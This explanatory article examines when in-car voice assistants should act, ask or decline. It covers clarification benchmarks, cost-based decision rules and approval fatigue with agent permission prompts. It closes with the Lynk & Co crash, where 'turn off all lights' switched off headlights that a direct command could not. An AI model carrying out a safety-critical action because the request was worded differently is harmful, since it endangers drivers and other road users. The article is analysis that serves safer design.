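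The researchers used a language model to write the dialogues, drawing on owners' manuals, navigation manuals and real in-car conversations. They produced 80 clarification dialogues about navigation and 72 about the car and its functions. Each of eleven models read a dialogue up to a chosen request and wrote the next reply. Three language models, in some cases ones that were also being tested, then voted on whether the reply met the criterion. Each measure had 50 test items.

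On average the models passed 58 per cent of the clarification items about navigation and 51 per cent of those about the car. They averaged 95 per cent at revising an answer after the driver changed the request. The following table compares clarification with *implicit understanding*, which tests whether a model can work out an indirect request, such as a tired driver's remark that the fuel is low.

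| Model | Implicit understanding (navigation / car) | Clarification (navigation / car) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92% / 100% | 84% / 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 96% | 78% / 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% / 98% | 52% / 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% / 98% | 48% / 24% |
| Average of all eleven | 92% / 96% | 58% / 51% |

The criterion for implicit understanding penalizes "excessive clarification requests", so a model that asked about everything would do well on clarification but badly on implicit understanding. GPT-5.1, which dates from November 2025, did well on both, so it wasn't asking every time. Qwen3 was excellent at inferring what drivers meant but asked in only about half of the cases where it should have, so a model can apparently be good at inference without being good at noticing when inference is not enough.

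These scores are rough. When three people judged each of 65 sample replies on clarification, they were unanimous on only 33. Their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic judges were also stricter, rejecting half of the replies that at least two of the three people had accepted. They failed one reply, to a driver stuck in traffic who asked about public transport, because the assistant described the bus and the train before asking which the driver preferred. Jeong and colleagues defend this strictness as suitable for cars. But if people can't agree on whether an assistant should have asked, "ask when in doubt" is a less definite rule than it sounds.

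The test also used only text, with no speech recognition errors and nobody driving, and other researchers can't rerun it on the same data, which belong partly to an industry partner. More importantly for the dispute, it rests on the assumption that asking is the right response to an unclear request, so a high score shows that a model follows the policy but not that drivers are safer or better served as a result.

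### A taxi that confirms every request

Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, went further and designed a self-driving taxi that checks every request with the passenger, even when the request is clear. Passengers can word a request however they like. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reduces it to one of three instructions (drive faster, drive more carefully or stop) and asks, "You want me to [action], is this correct?" The taxi changes how it drives only after the passenger agrees.

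The model chose the right instruction for 32 of 33 test requests, some of them indirect. Its one mistake was to interpret a request to stop as a request for more careful driving. This is a good argument for confirmation, since a passenger who heard "You want me to drive more carefully" could say no rather than have the taxi slow down a little and drive on.

However, the team never tried the confirmation step with passengers. They tested the language model on written requests and tested the driving separately, in a traffic simulation where commands arrived on a schedule. The simulated taxi had no collisions in 25 runs with each driving style, but this is evidence about the driving software, not the confirmation step. They did not measure how long a confirmation takes, whether passengers notice a wrong one, or how passengers feel about repeated confirmations.

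The rule also applies to "stop", which Braoui and colleagues intend for emergencies. If confirming the command takes four seconds, a taxi travelling at 50 km/h covers about 55 metres before it begins to brake. Stopping by mistake can be dangerous too, but a passenger who has seen a child run into the road shouldn't have to confirm the command. Constant confirmation is easiest to defend in a taxi, where the passenger, unlike a driver, has nothing else to do.

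### Saying yes without attending

The most common objection to frequent confirmation is that people stop paying attention to it. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

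Repetition made the testers less careful, but most of them would have approved the command even near the start. They may have cared less than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also promoting its own product, an automatic check that replaces most of the prompts and blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. A line of code on a screen is also harder to judge than "Springfield, Illinois?" spoken aloud. This report has no comparable figure for drivers, though a driver who has said "yes" to forty correct confirmations has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

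The subject of the question seems to matter. When Claude Code presented a plan for the work rather than a single command, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. They may have rejected plans more often than commands largely because plans contain more to disagree with, but the result suggests that people will still use a question to steer the assistant when it concerns something they have a view on.

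A long run of approvals is also poor evidence of what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An in-car assistant that learned preferences from a driver's confirmations would learn partly from answers given while the driver was concentrating on the road.

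Clarification questions take more thought to answer than a yes-or-no check, but they can reduce vigilance in another way. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a chat assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it answered. Two of the three answers each person received broke a requirement stated at the start. A participant might say they wanted to install the lock themselves and get a plan that respected this but took two weeks, despite a one-week deadline.

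People the assistant questioned were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reading the answer, an average of 55 seconds against 81 for the group that got no questions, and accepted more of the faulty answers unchanged, 52 per cent against 39. They accepted 60 per cent of faulty answers when the fault was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, and 43 per cent when it was in another part. A driver who has just answered "Missouri" may likewise assume that the assistant has planned the whole trip correctly, and not notice that the route uses the toll road they had asked to avoid.

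Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the questions led to answers that suited people better. Participants accepted 76 per cent of the correct answers after questions and 61 per cent without. Zheng and colleagues didn't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer, and their participants were typing at leisure rather than driving. Still, the result weakens the claim that asking keeps the user in charge, since a clarifying exchange can discourage the user from raising other doubts.

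### When people stop the questions

People who tire of being asked often find a way to stop the questions. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users of AI agents admitted choosing "Always Allow" just to stop permission prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and linked 80 of them to automatic approval, including a setting that allows every action without a prompt. Some users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. At Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

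These people kept using the tool but stopped using the safeguard. A driver whose assistant has no such setting might instead stop speaking to it and go back to the touchscreen, which would defeat the safety purpose of asking questions. None of these studies followed drivers, so it is unknown how many questions it would take for a driver to give up on the assistant.

The most irritating questions are those the assistant could have answered by looking. If the driver says "take me to my mother's" and the address book has one address for her, asking for the street wastes an exchange. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, counts it as a fault to ask several questions when a single look-up would have been enough, or to proceed on assumptions when a request is truly ambiguous. Needless questions take time, and they also teach the driver that the assistant's questions aren't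 worth attention.

### Asking only when the answer matters

Defenders of asking can accept most of this and keep a narrower version of their view, in which the assistant first resolves what it can from context and then asks only if the remaining readings would have different consequences. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff et al., 2025), a set of design principles for AI agents from Meta, recommends that an agent clarify and confirm "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". It treats personalisation as a way to settle what the user means without asking. A driver might ask for "a charger near the hotel with a restaurant", where the restaurant could be at the hotel or at the charger. If the hotel and the charger beside it both have restaurants, both readings lead to the same charger, so the assistant doesn't need to ask.

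Read literally, the principle would still make the assistant ask too often, for example about which of two Queen albums to play. Several proposals therefore consider how serious or lasting the difference between outcomes is. *EVA-Bench* faults an agent that takes an irreversible action on ambiguous input without confirming it, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze et al., 2026), a benchmark for spoken vehicle commands, separates two reasons for asking. An assistant should *clarify* when it lacks the information to choose an operation safely, and *require confirmation* when the operation could affect safety, access or privacy, even if the request was clear.

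Narrowing the rule also answers part of the objection about habit. If the assistant asks only twice a week, and only about headlights or a two-hour detour, the driver has fewer chances to learn to say "yes" automatically. The driver also can't answer "yes" to a question that offers a choice, such as "Illinois or Missouri?" But asking rarely won't by itself make people attentive, since about five in six of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session.

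The narrower rule gives up some of the simplicity that made asking attractive. The assistant now has to notice the second reading and judge how much the difference matters before it can decide whether to ask. That judgment brings the view close to weighing each question by the value of information, as *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) proposes.

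## The view that the choice should follow from expected costs

Whether an assistant acts or asks by default, it needs exceptions, such as headlights if it usually acts and music if it usually asks. Some researchers would do without a default and have the assistant estimate the *expected cost* of acting, asking and declining for each request, then choose the option with the lowest. An option's expected cost is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing 10 units has an expected cost of 1, the same as a certain loss of 1.

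### A rule for acting, asking or declining

A simple version of the rule needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the assistant's best reading is right.
- *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong reading.
- *q* is the cost of an exchange.
- *e* is the chance that the assistant still acts wrongly after the driver has answered, for instance because it misheard the answer.
- *r* is the cost of declining, which is mostly the driver's trouble in doing the task by hand.

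Acting costs nothing if the reading is right and *L* if it is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking costs *q* every time and leaves a chance *e* of losing *L*, so its expected cost is *q* + *eL*. Declining costs *r* whatever the driver meant. Asking therefore has a lower expected cost than acting when *q* + *eL* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is when *p* is below 1 − *e* − *q*/*L*.

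Only the ratios between the costs matter, so any unit will do. In the invented figures below, one unit is the cost of a short exchange on a quiet road (*q* = 1), and the driver's answer always makes the meaning clear (*e* = 0).

| Request | Invented loss *L* from a wrong guess | Ask if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| "Play something by Queen" | 2 | 0.5 |
| "Navigate to Springfield" | 10 | 0.9 |
| "Turn off the lights", at night | 1,000 | 0.999 |

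An assistant that is 80 per cent sure in all three cases would play the most likely album but ask about the town and the lights. If it used the same confidence threshold for everything, it would ask too often about music or too rarely about headlights.

Declining to act is sometimes safer than asking. Suppose that *L* is 1,000, the assistant is 95 per cent sure, 2 per cent of answers still lead to a wrong action, and declining has a cost of 3. The expected cost is then 50 for acting and 21 for asking, of which 20 comes from errors that remain after the driver has answered. If the other values stay the same, declining has a lower expected cost than asking whenever *L* is above 100, because the expected loss from those errors then outweighs the extra trouble of leaving the driver to turn a switch.

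The cost of an exchange also depends on the traffic. If a busy junction raises *q* from 1 to 5, the threshold for Springfield falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Suppose the assistant is 70 per cent sure that the driver means Springfield, Illinois, so that acting without asking has an expected cost of 3. It should ask on the quiet road, where asking costs 1, but start the route at the junction, where asking costs 5. If a delay would cost less than 2, it could do better by waiting for a red light and asking then.

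This assumes that the junction raises only the cost of asking. But a driver who has to object to a wrong route there is as busy as one who has to answer a question. If the junction also raised *L* fivefold, to 50, the threshold would return to 0.9.

### Horvitz's thresholds

Designers of assistants first applied the reasoning behind the rule in office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the chance that they would want to schedule something, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

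Horvitz gives a value between 0 and 1 to each of four outcomes, according to whether LookOut acts and whether the user wanted it to. The expected values of acting and of doing nothing are straight lines when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, and they cross at a threshold probability. If a wanted action gains *g* compared with doing nothing, and an unwanted action loses *h*, the threshold is *h*/(*g* + *h*). If an unwanted action loses three times as much as a wanted one gains, LookOut should act only when the probability that the user wants the service is above 75 per cent.

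Asking adds a third line, which lies between the other two at both ends because a question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action and less helpful than a wanted one. This gives two thresholds, and LookOut does nothing below the lower one, acts above the upper one, and asks in between.

Both thresholds shift with the user's situation. A user absorbed in another task loses more from an unwanted action, so LookOut should be more certain before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more if LookOut fails to help, so it should act on weaker evidence. A driver looking for an exit in heavy traffic is both absorbed and in a hurry, so one adjustment raises the thresholds while the other lowers them.

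LookOut also had two ways to avoid the choice. It waited to make an offer until the user had probably finished reading the message, so it waited longer when the message was longer. If it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. In a car, an assistant that hears "turn off the lights" might likewise switch off only the lamp over the back seat, since most interpretations of the request include that lamp.

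### Uncertainty at several levels

Clark and his co-workers gave no rule for how much understanding a given purpose requires. *Grounding Criterion* (Horvitz and Paek, 2000) proposed using decision theory to work this out. A companion paper, *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000), described Quartet, an architecture for spoken assistants that chooses the reply with the highest expected utility. Quartet estimates separate probabilities that the user is attending to it, that it identified the words, that it understood the intention, and that the user is engaged in a joint task with it.

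The separate estimates help because the best question to ask depends on what the system is unsure about. In one example, a visitor tells a prototype automated receptionist at Microsoft about a friend on the third floor and asks whether to call him or have the receptionist get him. The speech recogniser garbles this, and the system gives the most likely goal, asking for directions, a probability of only about one half. The receptionist could ask whether the visitor wants directions, but it is least sure of the words themselves, so it asks the visitor to repeat them.

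A second prototype, which changed slides during a talk, used a camera to estimate whether the speaker was addressing it or the audience, so it could ignore speech that was probably meant for someone else. A car assistant has to make the same distinction when a driver says "turn off the lights" to a child who is playing with the reading lamp. If the assistant asked which lights, it would interrupt a conversation that didn't involve it.

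Quartet also changes its replies when they keep failing. In a conversation where the user repeatedly corrects the slide program, confirming its best guess has the highest expected utility at first, but after the third turn, looking for the cause of the trouble becomes the better choice. Paek and Horvitz use individual conversations to show how the method works, but they don't compare Quartet with a simpler system, so their examples don't show how much it helps.

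### Costs counted in syllables

Paek and Horvitz took their utilities from users, through experiments or by asking them directly. In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) instead estimated costs from recorded conversations with a Swedish system that gave walking directions through a virtual city. The system could not track users' locations, so they had to describe their surroundings. Sixteen people produced 2,007 utterances.

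Skantze measured cost as the total number of syllables the user and the system spoke. This total was the best predictor of how satisfied users were, and accounted for 62 per cent of the variation. His model deals with uncertainty about whether the system recognised the words correctly, but the same arithmetic applies to choosing between possible meanings.

The system has four possible replies. If a user says "I can see a red building", it can accept this silently, display it ("Ok, a red building") and carry on, clarify it ("A red building?"), or reject it ("What did you say?"). The middle two correspond to act and announce and to confirmation. Their expected costs, with *p* as the chance that the system heard correctly, are as follows:

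- Accepting costs (1 − *p*) times the syllables that a misunderstanding adds to the conversation.
- Displaying costs a few syllables, plus the risk that the user lets an error pass. Users failed to correct 82 per cent of displayed errors.
- Clarifying costs the exchange, plus the risk that the user fails to confirm something correct, which happened 33 per cent of the time. The system then has to obtain the information again.
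- Rejecting costs *p* times the syllables needed to replace what the system threw away.

A misunderstood destination added 261.6 syllables on average, because users went the wrong way or had to state the goal again. Mistakes about landmarks added fewer. Working out a user's position took 97 syllables, and an error mattered more if the landmark ruled out more of the possible locations. A mailbox ruled out 78.2 per cent of them, so wrongly accepting one was expected to add about 76 syllables. "Two storey" ruled out 11.8 per cent, so wrongly accepting it was expected to add about 11.

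The following thresholds come from putting these figures into Skantze's formulas.

| What the system thinks it heard | Reject | Clarify | Display | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to go to an ATM" | *p* below 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.96 | Never | Above 0.96 |
| "I can see a mailbox" | Below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.83 | Above 0.83 |
| "I can see a two storey building" | Below 0.71 | Never | Never | Above 0.71 |

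The system should therefore be more certain about a destination than about a landmark, as in the Springfield example. But the table shows that the amount of information lost in a rejection also matters. The mailbox is so informative that the system should check it even at a probability of 0.2, whereas the number of storeys helps so little that asking about it would raise the expected cost.

Displaying performs badly because users corrected so few errors. Skantze suggests that they often didn't recognise the purpose of the short fragments, which the system spoke without suitable intonation. If users had left only 20 per cent of displayed errors uncorrected, displaying would have had the lowest expected cost for the ATM at probabilities between about 0.89 and 0.985. The case for act and announce in a car likewise depends on how often drivers object to a wrong announcement.

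Skantze derived the costs from conversations that used hand-set thresholds, and new thresholds would change the conversations and therefore the costs. He therefore presents the figures as the first step of a process that would have to be repeated. He had not yet tested whether a system using them did better. Syllables are also a poor measure of cost in a car, because they leave out the driver's attention and the harm done by a crash.

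### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is how much the answer to a question is expected to improve the assistant's action. If the assistant is 80 per cent sure the driver means Illinois and a wrong route costs 10, acting now has an expected cost of 2. A reliable answer would reduce that to 0, so the information is worth 2, and the assistant should ask if asking costs less than that. An answer is worth nothing if it can't change the action, as when both readings lead to the same charger.

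If the assistant updates its beliefs correctly, the driver's answer can't make its best action worse on average, because it could always ignore the answer. Any disadvantage of asking must therefore come from the exchange itself. The disadvantages can include effects on the driver that a count of words or seconds would miss, such as the reduced scrutiny that Zheng and colleagues found after clarifying questions.

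In September 2026 *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* applied this idea to assistants built on language models. The system it describes, REVOIR, works without a fixed list of readings and needs no special training. For an ambiguous question it goes through these steps:

1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
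2. REVOIR drafts an answer and scores it against each of the five intents. The weighted average is the expected reward for answering now.
3. It drafts five clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each intent, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that.
4. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing a reply.
5. It asks the best question if the result is higher than the value of answering now. Otherwise it answers.

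When the user can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR's second step also simulates the correction the user would give and counts the expected reward of a second attempt as part of the value of acting. A correction provides information, as a reply to a question does, but the user has to give one only if the first attempt was wrong.

How much this favours acting depends on how reliably the driver corrects mistakes. Suppose that a prompt correction in the Springfield example costs 2 units. If the driver always corrects a wrong route promptly, acting costs 0.4 units on average, because the guess is wrong in 20 per cent of cases. This is less than the 1 unit for a question. If the driver lets 82 per cent of errors pass, as Skantze's users did, acting costs about 1.7 units on average, and the assistant should ask.

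### REVOIR's two tests

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. One example is "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?", which could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. One language model acted as the user, and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The cost of a message was zero up to a word limit, then rose to 1 at twice the limit.

The researchers compared REVOIR with REIGN, an otherwise identical variant that chose questions to reduce its uncertainty. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, with the highest word limits.

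| Method | Questions per conversation | Corrections per conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 0 | Not allowed | 0.495 |
| REIGN | 9.06 | Not allowed | 0.536 |
| REVOIR | 5.57 | Not allowed | 0.553 |
| REIGN | 8.53 | 1.67 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.562 |

When users could make corrections, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions, and its total of questions and corrections fell from 5.57 to 3.85, while REIGN's total rose from 9.06 to 10.20. REVOIR didn't always have the highest score. Without corrections, a method that took a vote among 20 reasoning attempts scored 0.564 with about as many questions, though it processed more than three times as much text. REVOIR's main advantage was reaching similar scores with less effort from the user.

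Drivers may answer a question without thinking about it. One version of the test partly reflected this by having the simulated user respond to a fifth of the clarification requests with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR kept most of its advantage. With the small model, and with corrections allowed, it scored within 0.004 of REIGN and asked about half as many questions.

The second test, ADAPT, simulated household tasks such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences but no training on the task. It satisfied 58.8 per cent of preferences for users in those examples and 56.0 per cent for new users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant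 that always asked, so more answers did not by themselves lead to better actions.

Neither test involved driving or real users making their own requests. The researchers had nine people read some of the conversations from the first test and judge the answers as if they had asked the questions. People and the simulated user agreed in 72 of 89 cases on whether an answer was satisfactory. In six of the other 17, people accepted an answer that conflicted with the meaning they were supposed to have in mind. The simulated user would have corrected it. If drivers are equally lenient, a system tuned on simulated users will rely too much on drivers to correct it.

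REVOIR calculates the benefit of a question only one step ahead, for the current task, so it can undervalue questions whose answers may make later ones unnecessary. It also assumes that every question is equally effective, although people may start to ignore questions they hear often. Skantze names a similar limitation in his model, which does not account for how the usefulness of a reply changes when the system repeats it.

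### Questions chosen to reduce uncertainty

Many researchers choose questions by *information gain*, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. They usually measure uncertainty as *entropy*, in bits. Entropy is 1 bit when there are two equally likely readings and 0 when one reading is certain.

An assistant that maximises information gain may ask a different question from one that maximises the value of information. Suppose that a driver says "Take me to Springfield and play some Queen", and the assistant assigns probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent to two towns and 50 per cent to each of two albums. Asking about the album would remove 1 bit of uncertainty and asking about the town only 0.72, so an assistant that maximises information gain asks about the album. Now suppose that a wrong town counts as a loss of 10, a wrong album as a loss of 1, and each question as a loss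 of 1. The value of information is then 2 for the town and 0.5 for the album, so the assistant should ask about the town and pick an album without asking.

The REVOIR paper shows that information gain is a special case of its method, in which certainty itself is the reward and asking has no cost. REIGN kept asking because information gain rewards any answer that makes the assistant surer, even one that wouldn't change what the assistant does.

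Reducing uncertainty can still work well when a task succeeds only if the assistant knows exactly what the user wants. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a language model to ask questions during simulated customer service for shops and airlines. They rewarded each question according to how much its answer raised the probability the model assigned to the customer's true goal. Across five agents, the success rate rose by 3.7 per cent, with an average of 0.3 extra steps.

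The training also made the questions more selective. With one small model, the untrained version asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate, from 15.4 to 14.9 per cent. The trained version asked 1.3 and raised it to 17.8 per cent. In this set-up, however, the model considers whether to ask a question only after the agent has tried an operation and seen the result. That is acceptable for a failed database search, but it could be dangerous in a car if the operation is, for example, turning off the headlights.

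Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, use entropy to decide when to ask a clarifying question. Their method writes a question, samples ten possible answers from a language model, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. If the answers split evenly between different meanings, entropy is high and the request is probably ambiguous. For a sentence about a trunk, 60 per cent of the simulated answers referred to the back of a car and 40 per cent to a storage box. The assistant can ask about only a fixed share of requests, so it asks about those with the highest entropy.

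In a test on factual questions with the older model GPT-3, asking about the top-ranked 30 per cent of requests gave 49 per cent of the improvement from asking about all of them. The method did less well in several other tests, and in some it did worse than random choice would be expected to do.

Zhang and Choi also distinguish uncertainty about what the user means from the system's own lack of knowledge. If the assistant knows no route to either Springfield, the driver's answer won't help it, so *e* is high in the cost rule. But a fixed allowance of questions doesn't reflect the stakes. A choice between two equally likely albums has an entropy of 1 bit, while a request with a 95 per cent chance of meaning only the cabin lights has an entropy of 0.29 bits. The assistant would therefore ask about the music first, even if a mistake about the lights would be more serious.

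### Who decides what a mistake costs

Anyone who wants the assistant to ask less can choose a lower *L*, so the rule is only as impartial as the person who sets the costs. LookOut came with default values that users could change, and REVOIR lets users say how many words they are willing to read and write. Letting the user set the costs is sensible for music, because a wrong guess mainly affects the driver.

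A carmaker that sets the costs may have interests other than the driver's. It may favour questions if it worries about lawsuits, or guesses if it worries about reviewers calling the assistant slow. A driver who is tired of questions may choose values that stop them all, including the few that matter. In either case, the costs would at least be written down for a regulator or court to examine, whereas a designer who sets a threshold by intuition judges costs without recording them.

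For moderate losses, rough estimates are good enough. Doubling *L* from 10 to 20 moves the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95, which changes the decision only when *p* lies between those two values. Estimating *L* is harder when most of it comes from an event that almost never happens.

### Rare disasters

If the assistant turns off the headlights by mistake, the driver is usually alarmed and turns them back on. Nearly all of the expected loss comes from the occasional crash. Suppose a crash is a loss of ten million units, and keep the earlier values of 0.95 for *p*, 1 for *q*, 0.02 for *e* and 3 for *r*. With these figures, all of which are invented, the best reply depends on how often the mistake leads to a crash.

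| Crashes per mistake | *L* | Acting costs | Asking costs | Declining costs | Cheapest reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3 | Act |
| 1 in 200,000 | 50 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | Ask |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 21 | 3 | Decline |

Ordinary conversation records can't show which row is correct. Skantze's 2,007 utterances were enough to estimate the cost of a misheard reference to a mailbox, but a carmaker would need records of a very large number of headlight mistakes to tell whether one in 10,000 leads to a crash or one in 200,000. It could assume the highest plausible rate, but that would be a cautious choice rather than an estimate of expected cost.

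REVOIR's reward for completing a task also can't fall below zero, so a disastrous answer scores no worse than a useless one. Its definition of cost can include the harm of a wrong action, but in the question-answering test the cost depended only on the number of words. A version for cars would need to represent large losses and include the dangerous reading among the few it evaluates. If all five candidate readings concern cabin lamps, its estimate will omit the danger that the car's software applies the request to the headlights too.

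### Unreliable probabilities

The rule also assumes that *p* is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90 per cent of the readings the assistant rates at 90 per cent are right. Skantze warns that speech recognisers' confidence scores are not probabilities, though it should be possible to derive probabilities from them. Current language models would need to be tested to find out whether they are any better.

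Errors in *p* do little harm when the stakes are low. If the assistant is 80 per cent sure of an album and should be only 60 per cent sure, it is still right to play it. But when *L* is 1,000, an assistant that puts its chance of being right at 0.9995 calculates an expected loss of 0.5 from acting. If the true chance is 0.99, the expected loss is 10. Accurate probabilities therefore matter most for the requests where mistakes do the most damage.

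REVOIR's scores are too coarse to represent probabilities very close to 1. If the language model scores in whole numbers from 0 to 10 and gives one reading a 10 and the only other reading a 1, the first gets a weight of 0.91. If the other reading gets a 0 instead, the weight rises to 1 and the assistant treats the first reading as certain. With no score in between, the assistant can't express a probability of 0.999, so if it needs that probability before it acts, it can act only when the model scores the alternative at 0.

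Feedback can correct some of these errors. When users keep rejecting Quartet's high-confidence guesses, the system lowers the value it assigns to acting on a guess in similar circumstances. This helps with frequent mistakes that people notice, but headlight requests are rare, and the assistant has to handle them carefully from the start, not after several failures.

### Losses that fall on other people

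Horvitz evaluates actions by their value to the user, Skantze counts syllables in a two-party conversation, and REVOIR uses the user's own reward. None of these measures includes harm to people outside the car, such as a cyclist on an unlit road.

The calculation can include other road users by adding their expected losses to *L*, but then the driver should no longer be free to set *L*, at least for functions that affect others. Other road users' losses also belong in *q*, because a driver thinking about a question may fail to see a cyclist, so concern for them doesn't always favour asking.

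Some people will object to risking serious harm to a few people to give many drivers a little convenience. With *L* at 1,000, *q* at 1 and *e* at 0, an assistant that is right 99.95 per cent of the time should act without asking. Over a million requests, this avoids a million short exchanges but causes 500 wrong actions. The total cost is lower, but the harm may fall on people who gained nothing. A defender of the rule can reply that a million questions would distract drivers and might cause crashes too. That reply depends on how dangerous the questions are, and it doesn't work if the driver could safely have used a switch.

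The assistant doesn't have to calculate any of this while the car is moving. Horvitz points out that designers or users can set the thresholds directly. A carmaker could work through the functions in advance and record which replies the assistant may give for each one. If declining had the lowest expected cost at every probability the assistant could reliably estimate, the assistant would always decline, and the carmaker could remove that function from voice control.

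## The view that some functions should be closed to voice

Some people want carmakers to handle the most dangerous cases with a list of *locked functions*, which no spoken request can change while the car is moving, and to leave the rest to the assistant. Headlights are their main example, because of a crash in China in February 2026.

### The Lynk & Co crash

On 25 February, the driver of a Lynk & Co Z20, a compact electric SUV, was travelling at speed on an unlit highway and asked the voice assistant to turn off the reading lights. The headlights went out too. According to CleanTechnica's *Cars Shouldn’t Control Critical Safety Systems With Chatbots* (2026), the driver yelled at the assistant to turn them back on, and it answered that the function was "temporarily unavailable". The car then hit a guardrail. Ismail (2026) writes in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights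 With a Voice Command* that no injuries were reported and that the people in the car seemed to be talking normally just after the impact.

Mu Jun, a deputy general manager at Lynk & Co's sales company, apologised on the social network Weibo the next evening. Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* reports that the company had by then sent a software update to its cars. Mu said that after the update, drivers of a moving car could turn off the headlights only by hand.

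Mu confirmed that a voice command had wrongly switched off the headlights of a moving Z20 on the night of 25 February. The driver, who also posted dashcam video, said that attempts to turn the headlights back on failed and that the darkness caused the crash. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* says the mistake "allegedly" led to the crash.

Accounts differ on when the crash happened. CleanTechnica puts it at 1 a.m. and News18a's *Lynk & Co Z20 Headlight Glitch Causes Crash; Emergency OTA Fix Deployed* (2026) in the early hours, but a later News18a report (2026) puts it in the evening. Mu's "night of February 25" could mean either.

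They also differ on what the driver said, which matters more. Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) quotes the request as "turn off the reading light", while 黄 reports that the driver asked to turn off "all" the reading lights. If the driver did say "all", missing the word "reading" would have been enough for the assistant to hear a request to turn off every lamp on the car. A March report by News18a (2026) describes the error this way.

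It is also unclear why the driver couldn't turn the headlights back on by hand. CleanTechnica blames Lynk & Co for removing the headlight stalk, but the other accounts of the crash don't repeat this claim. Mu's promise that drivers can still turn the headlights off manually implies that the car has a manual control, but it could be on the touchscreen. News18a's first report says only that the driver panicked and couldn't restore the lights in time. At 100 km/h a car covers about 280 metres in ten seconds, so the driver would have travelled a long way in the dark during even a short exchange with the assistant.

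### Why "all lights" got through

Owners of other brands soon tried similar commands. Ismail, citing the website CnEVPost, writes that the cars mostly refused a direct command to switch off the headlights, but a vague command about "all lights" worked on some models. News18a's *Multiple Smart Car Brands Exposed for Voice-Activated Headlight Malfunction* (2026) compared five brands two days after the crash.

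| Brand | Response to spoken requests to turn off the exterior lights |
|---|---|
| Zeekr | Turned off the headlights while driving, on "turn off all lights" |
| Deepal (S05 model) | Turned off the exterior lights at once, on the same command |
| Tesla | Told the driver to park first |
| Xiaomi | Required the car to be in Park |
| XPeng | Allowed it only through shortcuts the user had set up; customer service said low beams had to be turned off by hand |

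The likeliest explanation is that some carmakers had attached the safety check to a particular command and not to the headlights themselves. The two requests would then take different paths through the software:

1. A driver says "turn off the headlights". The assistant converts this into the operation "headlights off", and a rule refuses that operation while the car is moving.
2. A driver says "turn off all lights". The assistant converts this into a separate operation, "all lights off", which the rule doesn't mention.
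3. The car carries out the second operation lamp by lamp. When it reaches the headlights, it doesn't go back to the rule.

News18a's March report on the Z20 fits this explanation. It says the car's centralised electronics did not adequately isolate permissions for safety-critical operations, so an instruction from the assistant could reach the headlights.

Zeekr's customer support told News18a that drivers could normally switch off the headlights by voice only when the car was in Park. So the company seems to have had the right rule already, but a differently worded request bypassed it.

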